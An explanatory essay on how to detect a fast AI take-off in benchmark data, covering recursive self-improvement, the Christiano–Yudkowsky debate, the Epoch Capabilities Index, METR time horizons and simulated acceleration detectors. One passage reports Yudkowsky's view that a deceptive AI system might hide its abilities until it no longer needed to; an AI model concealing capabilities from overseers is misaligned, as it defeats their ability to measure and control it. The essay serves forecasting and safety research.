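# Testing for a fast AI take-off: benchmark trends, developers' leads and rival explanations

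## What a fast take-off would look like in the data

A fast take-off is a rise in AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or less. People who expect one usually think it will start once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Better AI would then do better research, which would produce still better AI. For decades, the only support for the idea was argument. Developers have now released enough models, and researchers have tested them on enough tasks, that anyone can plot the results over time and look for a take-off.

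People who look for a fast take-off in the data often conflate three claims: that AI progress has sped up, that AI caused the speed-up by contributing to research, and that the speed-up will sustain itself. Each can be true without the next. A company may progress faster because it buys chips at a faster rate, even if its AI systems contribute nothing. Giving researchers a good coding assistant may also make their work permanently faster without leading to any further speed-up.

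### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and pointed out that such a machine could design a better one, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this would repeat. The first system creates the second, the second creates the third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. The paper uses the term broadly, even when humans still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out.

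*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier paper from the same organisation, Forethought, gives a more concrete version. Developers improve AI by using more computing power or by improving the software, which here includes a model's architecture, its training method and its data. If an AI system could replace the human researchers who do the software work, its developer could soon run orders of magnitude more copies of it than there are leading human researchers. Each improvement the copies found would make them more capable or cheaper to run, so the next improvement would come sooner. If this continued on a fixed stock of hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, which would not require a sudden leap in capability at any step.

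Several things slow the loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training a new generation of models can take months. Whether the loop overcomes these limits depends on how quickly AI adds research effort compared with how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Part of the loop is already running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Humans still chose which problems to work on, and their review of the code had become a new bottleneck. Anthropic relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace.

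Heavy use of AI in research does not by itself show that the loop can keep going. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls a loop self-sustaining if it would accelerate AI progress even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. This condition is demanding, and it is hard to check because both keep growing. Tadepalli also notes that the field has no standard measure of how automated AI research is, and that each leading developer reports different statistics.

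### A sudden break or a fast curve

The older dispute about take-off was mostly about what the world would look like shortly before very powerful AI arrived. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued for change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a process of between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took the gradualist side. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued for a continuous acceleration spread across the economy rather than a breakthrough within a small group.

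*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay summarising a long exchange between the two men, reports Christiano's forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Economic data could refute this forecast. At the time of the exchange, output doubled about every 25 years. Christiano's main reason is that whoever can build a remarkable thing could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would still be very useful. Ships, computers and chess engines all improved this way. He still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

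Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to infer that something "slightly worse" would be "almost as useful". Nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, he argued, and a nuclear bomb either works or does not. His favourite example was evolution. The steps from monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, yet only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a large unused ability. AI companies, he said, constantly select for usefulness and would pick up such easy gains as they went. Yudkowsky granted that this should change the curve somewhat, but saw no reason it should make the curve smooth.

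I think the reply greatly weakens the chimpanzee analogy, but it doesn't settle the question, because Yudkowsky had another argument that doesn't need an analogy. He argued that laws of steady technical progress describe what human minds achieve at human speed, so there is no reason to expect the old rate to continue once those minds build a much faster or better one. Christiano accepted that AI would improve AI and that growth would run away. He disputed only that this would cause a sudden break in the trend, because he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it.

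Charts are a better test of Christiano's view than of Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected a gradual steepening that would be visible well before the extreme phase, whereas Yudkowsky's view does not imply any such warning. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy, and that a deceptive system might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. A smooth chart is therefore only weak evidence against his view.

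A continuous take-off can still be fast. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defined take-off speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His model contains no sudden break, but its central estimate for this period was about three years, with AI far beyond human level perhaps a year or less after that.

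Smooth growth can also look abrupt when the data combine it with something larger. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by treating total output as human output plus AI output. In an invented example, human output stays constant while AI output starts at 1% of it and triples every year. Total output grows by 2% in the first year, 6% in the second, 17% in the third and 43% in the fourth, even though AI output grows at a constant rate. This is one reason to look for a take-off in measurements of the AI systems themselves, where it should appear sooner than in GDP.

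### What the charts measure

Most such measurements start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. A benchmark reaches saturation when models solve nearly all of it, and after that scores barely move however much the models improve. According to Anthropic, models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to saturation in two years, and many benchmarks saturate somewhat below 100% because some of their questions are ambiguous or have no solution.

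The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get round this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a talk on AI progress that the index uses more than 40 benchmarks. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by using models that were tested on several of them. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones extend the scale. Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, explains that only the distance between two models is meaningful, so a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points.

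Anthropic computes the AECI from its internal benchmark results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes it as Anthropic's version of the ECI (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on it. The two indices use different inputs, so readers can't compare their values directly, but they can compare how the slope of each changes over time.

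METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR measures how long skilled humans need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. A one-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model may finish those tasks in minutes, and it may fail at many shorter ones.

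All these measures share the weakness that progress on them may be narrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones, and allows for the possibility that AI systems improve at AI research benchmarks without improving at most economically valuable work. A steep line on a chart based largely on coding tasks may mainly reflect progress in coding.

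### Five shapes

The theories imply a handful of shapes for a chart of the frontier, which is the best score that any model has reached by each date. This table uses invented scores at one-year intervals.

| Shape | Scores | When a feedback loop would produce it | What else would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | AI's contribution only offsets the growing difficulty of research | Steady growth in computing power and staff |
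| One-off jump | 100, 110, 120, 140, 150, 160 | AI finds one large improvement and then adds little | A new training method, or one unusually large model |
| Steeper line | 100, 110, 120, 140, 160, 180 | AI multiplies research output by a fixed amount | Faster growth in spending, or a new method that keeps yielding gains |
| Ever-steepening curve | 100, 110, 122, 137, 156, 180 | Each gain brings the next one sooner | Spending whose growth itself keeps accelerating |
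| Plateau | 100, 110, 120, 126, 129, 130 | The loop runs into a limit | Saturated benchmarks, or a shortage of chips or electricity |

Only the ever-steepening curve is characteristic of a self-sustaining loop, and even that has a rival explanation. The jump and the steeper line have the same first four scores, so nobody can tell them apart when the surprising 140 appears. The steeper line and the ever-steepening curve both end at 180 and differ by at most four points along the way. Measurement errors in real scores make the patterns even harder to distinguish.

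The apparent trend also depends on which models the chart includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone who plots only the company's public models can argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the slope otherwise unchanged. He argues that adding the unreleased internal models rules out that reading and shows a steeper slope instead.

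A little mathematics shows where the shapes come from. Forethought's 2026 paper starts from a standard equation for the loop, in which $A$ is AI capability and its rate of improvement depends on its current level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

If $r = 0$, capability has no effect on the rate and $A$ rises in a straight line. If $r$ is between 0 and 1, $A$ rises faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. At $r = 1$ growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Above 1 the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. The paper's author doubts that anyone in the field believes capability would really become infinite. Some limit would first bend the curve into an S, but the model could still fit well over a short time and a huge range of capability. The paper also finds that the curve can go to infinity at a finite date only if the time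 needed to go round the loop shrinks towards zero. The interval between one generation of models and the next is therefore worth tracking alongside the scores.

But $A$ and the ECI are different measures, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Suppose an index rises by the same number of points each time $A$ doubles. Exponential growth in $A$ then appears as a straight line on the index, even though a feedback loop is producing it. Weaker feedback, with $r$ between 0 and 1, appears as a line that gradually flattens. Only growth faster than exponential bends upwards. The same holds for time horizons, which researchers usually plot on an axis where each doubling takes up equal space. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a related worry about diminishing returns: if each equal step in capability needs exponentially more effective compute, even rapid growth in the inputs gives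 only a slow, steady rise.

Whether the line stays straight or steepens is thus weak evidence about whether a loop exists. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of successive development cycles. In that model, the loop can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. The paper recommends measuring the loop's parts as well as its output: how strongly AI contributes to research, how much of an improvement carries over into the next system, how long a development cycle lasts, and how fast further progress gets harder.

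### A lead that grows

If recursive self-improvement happens inside one company and draws on that company's best models, the data should also show the company pulling away from its rivals. Forethought lists this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, which it says would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

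A lead in index points can mislead because it can grow while the lead in time stays the same. Suppose a rival follows the leader's exact path six months later. While both gain 10 points a year, the leader is 5 points ahead. Once both gain 20 points a year, the lead grows to 10 points, although the rival is still six months behind. Any general acceleration widens gaps in points, whatever its cause.

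A loop inside one company should also lengthen its lead in months. Suppose the leader scores 150 and the rival 145, six months behind, and only the leader speeds up, from 10 points a year to 20. After one year the scores are 170 and 155, and the leader passed 155 nine months earlier. After two years the scores are 190 and 165, and the lead is fifteen months. But the lead takes half a year to start growing, because until then the rival is still reaching scores that the leader passed at the old speed.

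The lead might not grow even if the loop is real. In a short post on an effective altruism forum, METR researcher Parker Whitfill describes one way this could happen. If OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the steps in between. Whitfill doubts that OpenAI could stop this by banning the use of its model to help competitors, and asks whether anyone has shown how it could, legally or technically. A company could keep its best model to itself, but then outsiders who compare only released models would underestimate its lead.

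Ideas leak in more ordinary ways too. Rivals read published papers and work out how products work, and researchers take what they know to new employers. Rivals may also run the same loop. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If several companies automate their research at about the same pace, the whole frontier speeds up while the lags in months stay the same. That is closer to Christiano's picture of a widely shared acceleration than to a breakthrough in one small group.

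Up to 2025, the leading developers were not increasing their lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models shrank during a year of rapid improvement. That counts against a strong feedback loop confined to one company in that year, but it is only weak evidence about a loop shared by several companies, or about models that nobody outside their developers has tested. A growing lead would not prove there was a loop either, since a company can also get ahead by buying more chips or because its rivals pause.

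### How much faster is "fast"?

None of this defines how large a speed-up would have to be to count as dramatic. In a pilot survey in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put a number on it by asking about a more than threefold rise in the rate of AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines this rise in terms of growth in effective compute, which is how much a developer would have had to scale up computing power to match a newer model using only an older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

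The survey question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The two years would have to begin by the start of 2027, and a year's worth of the older progress would have to take four months or less on average. Because effective compute grows by multiplication, tripling the pace means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year in the older period (an invented rate), it would have to grow at least a thousandfold a year in the new one. On a chart where each doubling takes up equal space, the line would be at least three times as steep on average over the two years.

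Eight experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting events of all kinds, gave a median of 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They saw the most room for acceleration in post-training enhancements, the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run.

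The participants then answered again, assuming that AI systems had achieved certain results. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The groups converged almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The assumption that AI beat humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long AI research tasks, changed neither group's forecast much, because many participants already expected models to saturate it by 2027. A hypothetical consensus among specialists that AI could replace human researchers had a larger effect. It raised the experts' forecast above 50%, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

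The groups differed most over what would follow. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap did not close even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

The sample was only eighteen people, and just five of the eight experts had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning. METR calls the results suggestive, and reports that some participants may have understood the definitions differently and that answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The threshold is more useful than the percentages, but it is hard to apply. No single benchmark can compare models of such different strength, so the survey relied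 on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge what counts as "the same performance". A large enough rise in spending could also cross the threshold without any help from AI, because effective compute combines spending with better algorithms.

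## A simulated acceleration: how soon could a test notice?

An acceleration at the frontier looks like steady progress until enough new models have come out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how long that takes by simulating an acceleration with a known start date. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. The paper's method of combining benchmarks is also the basis of the ECI.

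### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Here the students are AI models and the exams are benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capabilities are close to its difficulty. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three units above.

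Suppose that model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one, and that neither has taken the other's test. The formula puts each model level with its own benchmark. But the scores don't show how far apart the two benchmarks are, so nobody can tell from them which model is better. Now suppose B also takes the easy benchmark and scores 95%. If both slopes are 1, B is three units above the easy benchmark. Since A is level with that benchmark, B is also three units above A. The hard benchmark is level with B, so the formula predicts that A would score about 5% on it.

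In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the fit needs many such overlaps. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The fit used no release dates or figures for computing power, so nothing in it forces capability to rise over time. The frontier still rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

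The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The paper fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch fixes the ECI's scale by setting two models at 130 and 150.

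Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the Bayesian method Epoch now uses to fit the index, which starts with a very wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty and uses the benchmark scores to narrow it. The published ECI is the average of the remaining values. It comes with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions of the fit hold. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixes their ECI scores, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

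### The experiment

To test for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues generated artificial models whose true capabilities they knew. In one example setting, 600 models came out at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Their capabilities followed a straight line that became twice as steep at the start of 2027, with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. Thirty artificial benchmarks got harder at a constant rate throughout. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the team used the formula to calculate its scores. They then discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

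The detector received only the scores, so it first reconstructed the capabilities from them. It then fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the frontier models. The fit determined the date of the breakpoint and both slopes. If the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one, the team counted an acceleration as detected.

The detector picked up a doubling of the rate about three months after it began. With moderate noise and every model accelerating, it usually took two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

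The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference to how soon the detector picked it up. It detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one. This may be because the artificial benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. After an eightfold acceleration, the models would soon score close to 100% on most of them, and the team discarded such scores.

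The detector also raised many false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period of observation. If there were a 20% chance that the rate had doubled, and the detector never missed a real doubling, 100 such cases would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of a doubling from 20% to only 40%.

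Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Rerunning it every month also raises the chance of a false alarm. To address this, they suggest drawing on methods from sequential testing, the branch of statistics that deals with data arriving over time.

### Three months on the real index

Suppose the ECI frontier has been rising 14 points a year and the rate doubles to 28. Over the next three months the frontier gains 7 points instead of 3.5, putting it 3.5 points above the old trend. After six months it is 7 points above, and after a year 14.

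Single scores are too imprecise for a 3.5-point difference to be conclusive. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.4 a score of 156.2 (interval 153.7 to 163.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 (interval 158.4 to 170.3). These intervals extend about 2.5 to 3 points below the score and 7.5 to 9 points above it. If a new model scored 3.5 points above the old line, the bottom of its interval would be only just above the line, which is itself based on earlier scores that are just as uncertain.

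The intervals may make the comparison look less reliable than it is. The same table gives GPT-5 an interval from 147.3 to 156.3, even though its score is set at 150 by definition. Some of the uncertainty therefore seems to apply to the whole scale. An error that moves all the top models up or down together has little effect on the distances between them.

A trend test can also use several models at once, but the simulation supplies far more data points than the real frontier does. It adds 60 models a year, or about 15 in three months, and in the broad scenario all of them lie close to the same line. In Epoch's table, the top score rose on about seven dates between August 2025 and April 2026, or roughly once every six weeks. Three months might therefore bring two new records, one 1.75 points above the old line and the other 3.5.

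The simulated noise was also small compared with these intervals. It was 0.05 units, or between 1 and 1.5 ECI points, judging by the distance between the two anchor models. If the rate of progress doubles from 0.55 units a year, the frontier is 0.14 units above the old line after three months, nearly three times the noise. The three-month figure is therefore better read as what the method can achieve with good data.

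### When the data are less helpful

The simulated acceleration began on a single day. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods. A feedback loop would probably speed up progress gradually. If the rate climbed evenly from 14 to 28 points a year over twelve months, the frontier would be only 0.4 points above the old trend line after three months, and would take eight and a half months to get 3.5 points above it.

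The benchmarks also have to be hard enough to register the new models. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. The formula shows what happens to a model's score when its capability rises by the 3.5 points of the worked example:

| Benchmark | Slope | Gain for a model at 145.4 | Gain for a model at 160 |
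|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 7 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 18 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

ARC-AGI is the better of the two benchmarks for measuring capability near its own difficulty, but the worse one 15 points higher. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, generalises this by calculating how precisely a benchmark measures capability at each level. The calculation uses the benchmark's difficulty, its slope and the scatter of real scores around the predicted ones.

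Faster progress also saturates benchmarks sooner. A gain of about 13 ECI points takes a model from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI. The frontier gains that much in eleven months at 14 points a year, and in less than six at 28 points a year. To keep the index equally precise, benchmark designers would have to produce hard new tests twice as fast. New tests also help little at first. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them.

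In an extreme case, the index might have no score for the model that mattered most. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on almost everything would be left out until harder tests were available. Developers can cause a similar delay by keeping their best models private. The simulation omits this delay because it treats every model as available for testing from the date it appears on the trend line.

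If developers suddenly began to tune their models harder for well-known benchmarks, the detector could also falsely signal an acceleration. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of such tuning, but it is almost as large as the 0.14 units by which a doubled rate of progress would raise the frontier in three months.

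A single number per model also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If progress sped up only in coding, the effect on the index would therefore depend on how many coding benchmarks it contains. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent attempt to refit the index, uses four axes of skill for this reason, but each axis then has fewer scores behind it, which makes early detection harder.

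### Does a capability point have a fixed size?

One slope can be called twice as steep as another only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Degrees Celsius meet this condition for temperature, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability meets it.

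The logistic curve determines the size of an ECI point. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. These gains are equal because the formula uses that curve, not because anyone discovered that they are equal gains in capability. Lewis compares this to IQ, where the testers' choice of a bell curve determines how far apart two scores are.

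Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. Lewis nevertheless considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. When he replaced each model's ECI with its rank, the two correlated at about 0.97, so the broad picture stays much the same, but the spacing between neighbouring models changes. This matters less for a chart covering several years than for a test that tries to spot an acceleration after three months, because such a test relies on a few small gaps.

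He worries more that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers build new tests to separate the models of the day. If progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models more and more finely, scores could keep climbing at a steady pace. The formula can distinguish these two changes only under the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which may be shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores establish the order of the models but not the distances between them, because any stretching of the axis that preserved the order would fit equally well.

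Epoch AI says that a 5-point gain on the ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would multiply the horizon about sevenfold each year. Lewis doubts that either measure shows the true shape of progress. He points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

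Epoch considers the ECI linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Epoch calls the absolute slope meaningless but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. This does not answer Lewis's objection that the steps are equal only by stipulation.

Stretching an axis explains a smooth bend more easily than a sudden break. To turn one straight line into two, with the second twice as steep, the stretch would have to double the size of every point above exactly the score the frontier had reached on the date of the break. That would be an odd coincidence unless the benchmarks changed at the same time.

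Lewis thinks they may have done so in 2024, when the real data show a possible break. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release reasoning models. He estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He calls this analysis far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if the newer benchmarks did separate models more sharply and the formula correctly allowed for it.

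Some comparisons avoid the problem because they need only the order of the scores. A rival's lag in months, for example, stays the same however anyone stretches the score axis. Lewis also accepts that some ways of stretching it are absurd, and that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a unit. A rise as extreme as a fast take-off should therefore be visible on any reasonable scale. His objection applies much more strongly to a doubling of the slope, especially if it coincides with a change in the benchmarks.

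### Looking for a "jolt"

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposed a different signal, the rate at which acceleration itself changes, which he calls a jolt. If $C(t)$ is capability at time $t$, its first derivative is the speed of progress, its second is the acceleration, and its third is the jolt. Orban hypothesizes that AI capability shows a sustained positive jolt, for example because of a feedback loop.

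His detector smooths a series of capability values, estimates the three derivatives and looks for a jolt that is large and lasts long enough. In simulations it found 95% of true jolts when noise was low and 85% when noise was high, with false-alarm rates of 5% and 15%. Orban's detector worked directly on simulated capability values, while that of Ho and colleagues had to reconstruct capability from incomplete benchmark scores, so these figures are not directly comparable with their 38%.

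A positive third derivative is also a poor sign of a take-off. Ordinary exponential growth, $C(t)=e^{kt}$ with $k>0$, has a third derivative of $k^3e^{kt}$, which is always positive even though the doubling time is constant. Orban concedes that a positive jolt does not by itself make doubling times shrink. The third derivative of the same growth is zero on a logarithmic axis.

Orban did not apply the detector to a real series of benchmark results. He describes how someone could analyse long-running benchmarks such as ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and says that empirical validation will have to wait for suitable data.

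## The 2024 speed-up: Epoch's comparison of four measures

The best score on the ECI rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI found this by fitting two joined straight lines to the real frontier, much as Ho and colleagues did in their simulation. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which made up the frontier. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of 85%, which Epoch rounds to 90%.

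Two joined lines can never fit worse than one, because they can always take the same slope. Epoch therefore compared the fits on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalize every extra parameter and on which lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the single line, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. The AIC gap means the data support the bend about 13 times as strongly as a single line. This probably overstates the support a little, because searching through 5,000 dates gives the fit more freedom than one ordinary parameter does. When Epoch randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

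The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but the size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. A similar fit to METR's time horizons dated the change to October 2024 and estimated an increase in slope of only 40%. Epoch compared its two-slope line only with a straight line, so a smooth curve might fit the data just as well.

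### Four measures

The missing comparison is in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which covers four measures of capability:

- The ECI.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, so that each doubling counts equally.
- A mathematics index, which combines models' answers to individual questions from several tests. They range from school competition problems to FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are at research level.
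- An index built from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

For the last two, Epoch used the same kind of logistic formula as for the ECI, but applied it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. It corrected the WeirdML scores for lucky guesses and for tasks on which a score of 100% is impossible.

The four measures are not independent, because WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in the ECI and many of the same models appear in all four series. Their agreement is still a partial check on Lewis's worry that new benchmarks caused the 2024 bend in the ECI, because METR's scale comes from human working times and not from the spacing of benchmark scores.

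### Eight curves and a forecasting test

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, $y$ is the score, $t$ is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
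| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined lines | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at the date $t_0$ |

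The two lines in the reasoning split don't have to meet, so the split allows a jump as well as a change of slope. The hyperbola is the finite-time explosion from Forethought's equation. METR's measure is already a logarithm, so exponential growth in it would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Fitting all eight curves to the complete data and choosing the closest fit would favour the most flexible curve. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a straight line, because it becomes one when $c=0$. A polynomial with 17 coefficients could pass exactly through all 17 points of the earlier ECI frontier, but its forecasts for the following year would be absurd.

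Epoch instead tested how well each curve forecast later scores. It fitted each one to the early part of a series, up to June 2024 for the ECI, and compared the predictions with the scores that followed. Then it added one more observation, fitted the curve again and repeated the comparison until the data ran out. A curve that fitted chance variation in the early data too closely would forecast poorly. Epoch chose its main measure in advance, which was the error over the next six months. It squared the errors before averaging them, so one large error counted more than several small ones.

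Epoch also repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the frontier into daily values, so that a burst of releases would not count for more than a quiet period. To test how stable the top ranking was, Epoch dropped single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, and counted how often a different curve ranked first. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

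### Reasoning models

Progress sped up on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. On those three, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models' line began with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep as the other line.

An Epoch AI update, with data up to 1 September 2026, measures the speed-up on the ECI. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the frontier has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When those first models appeared, the new trend line was already 4.7 points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

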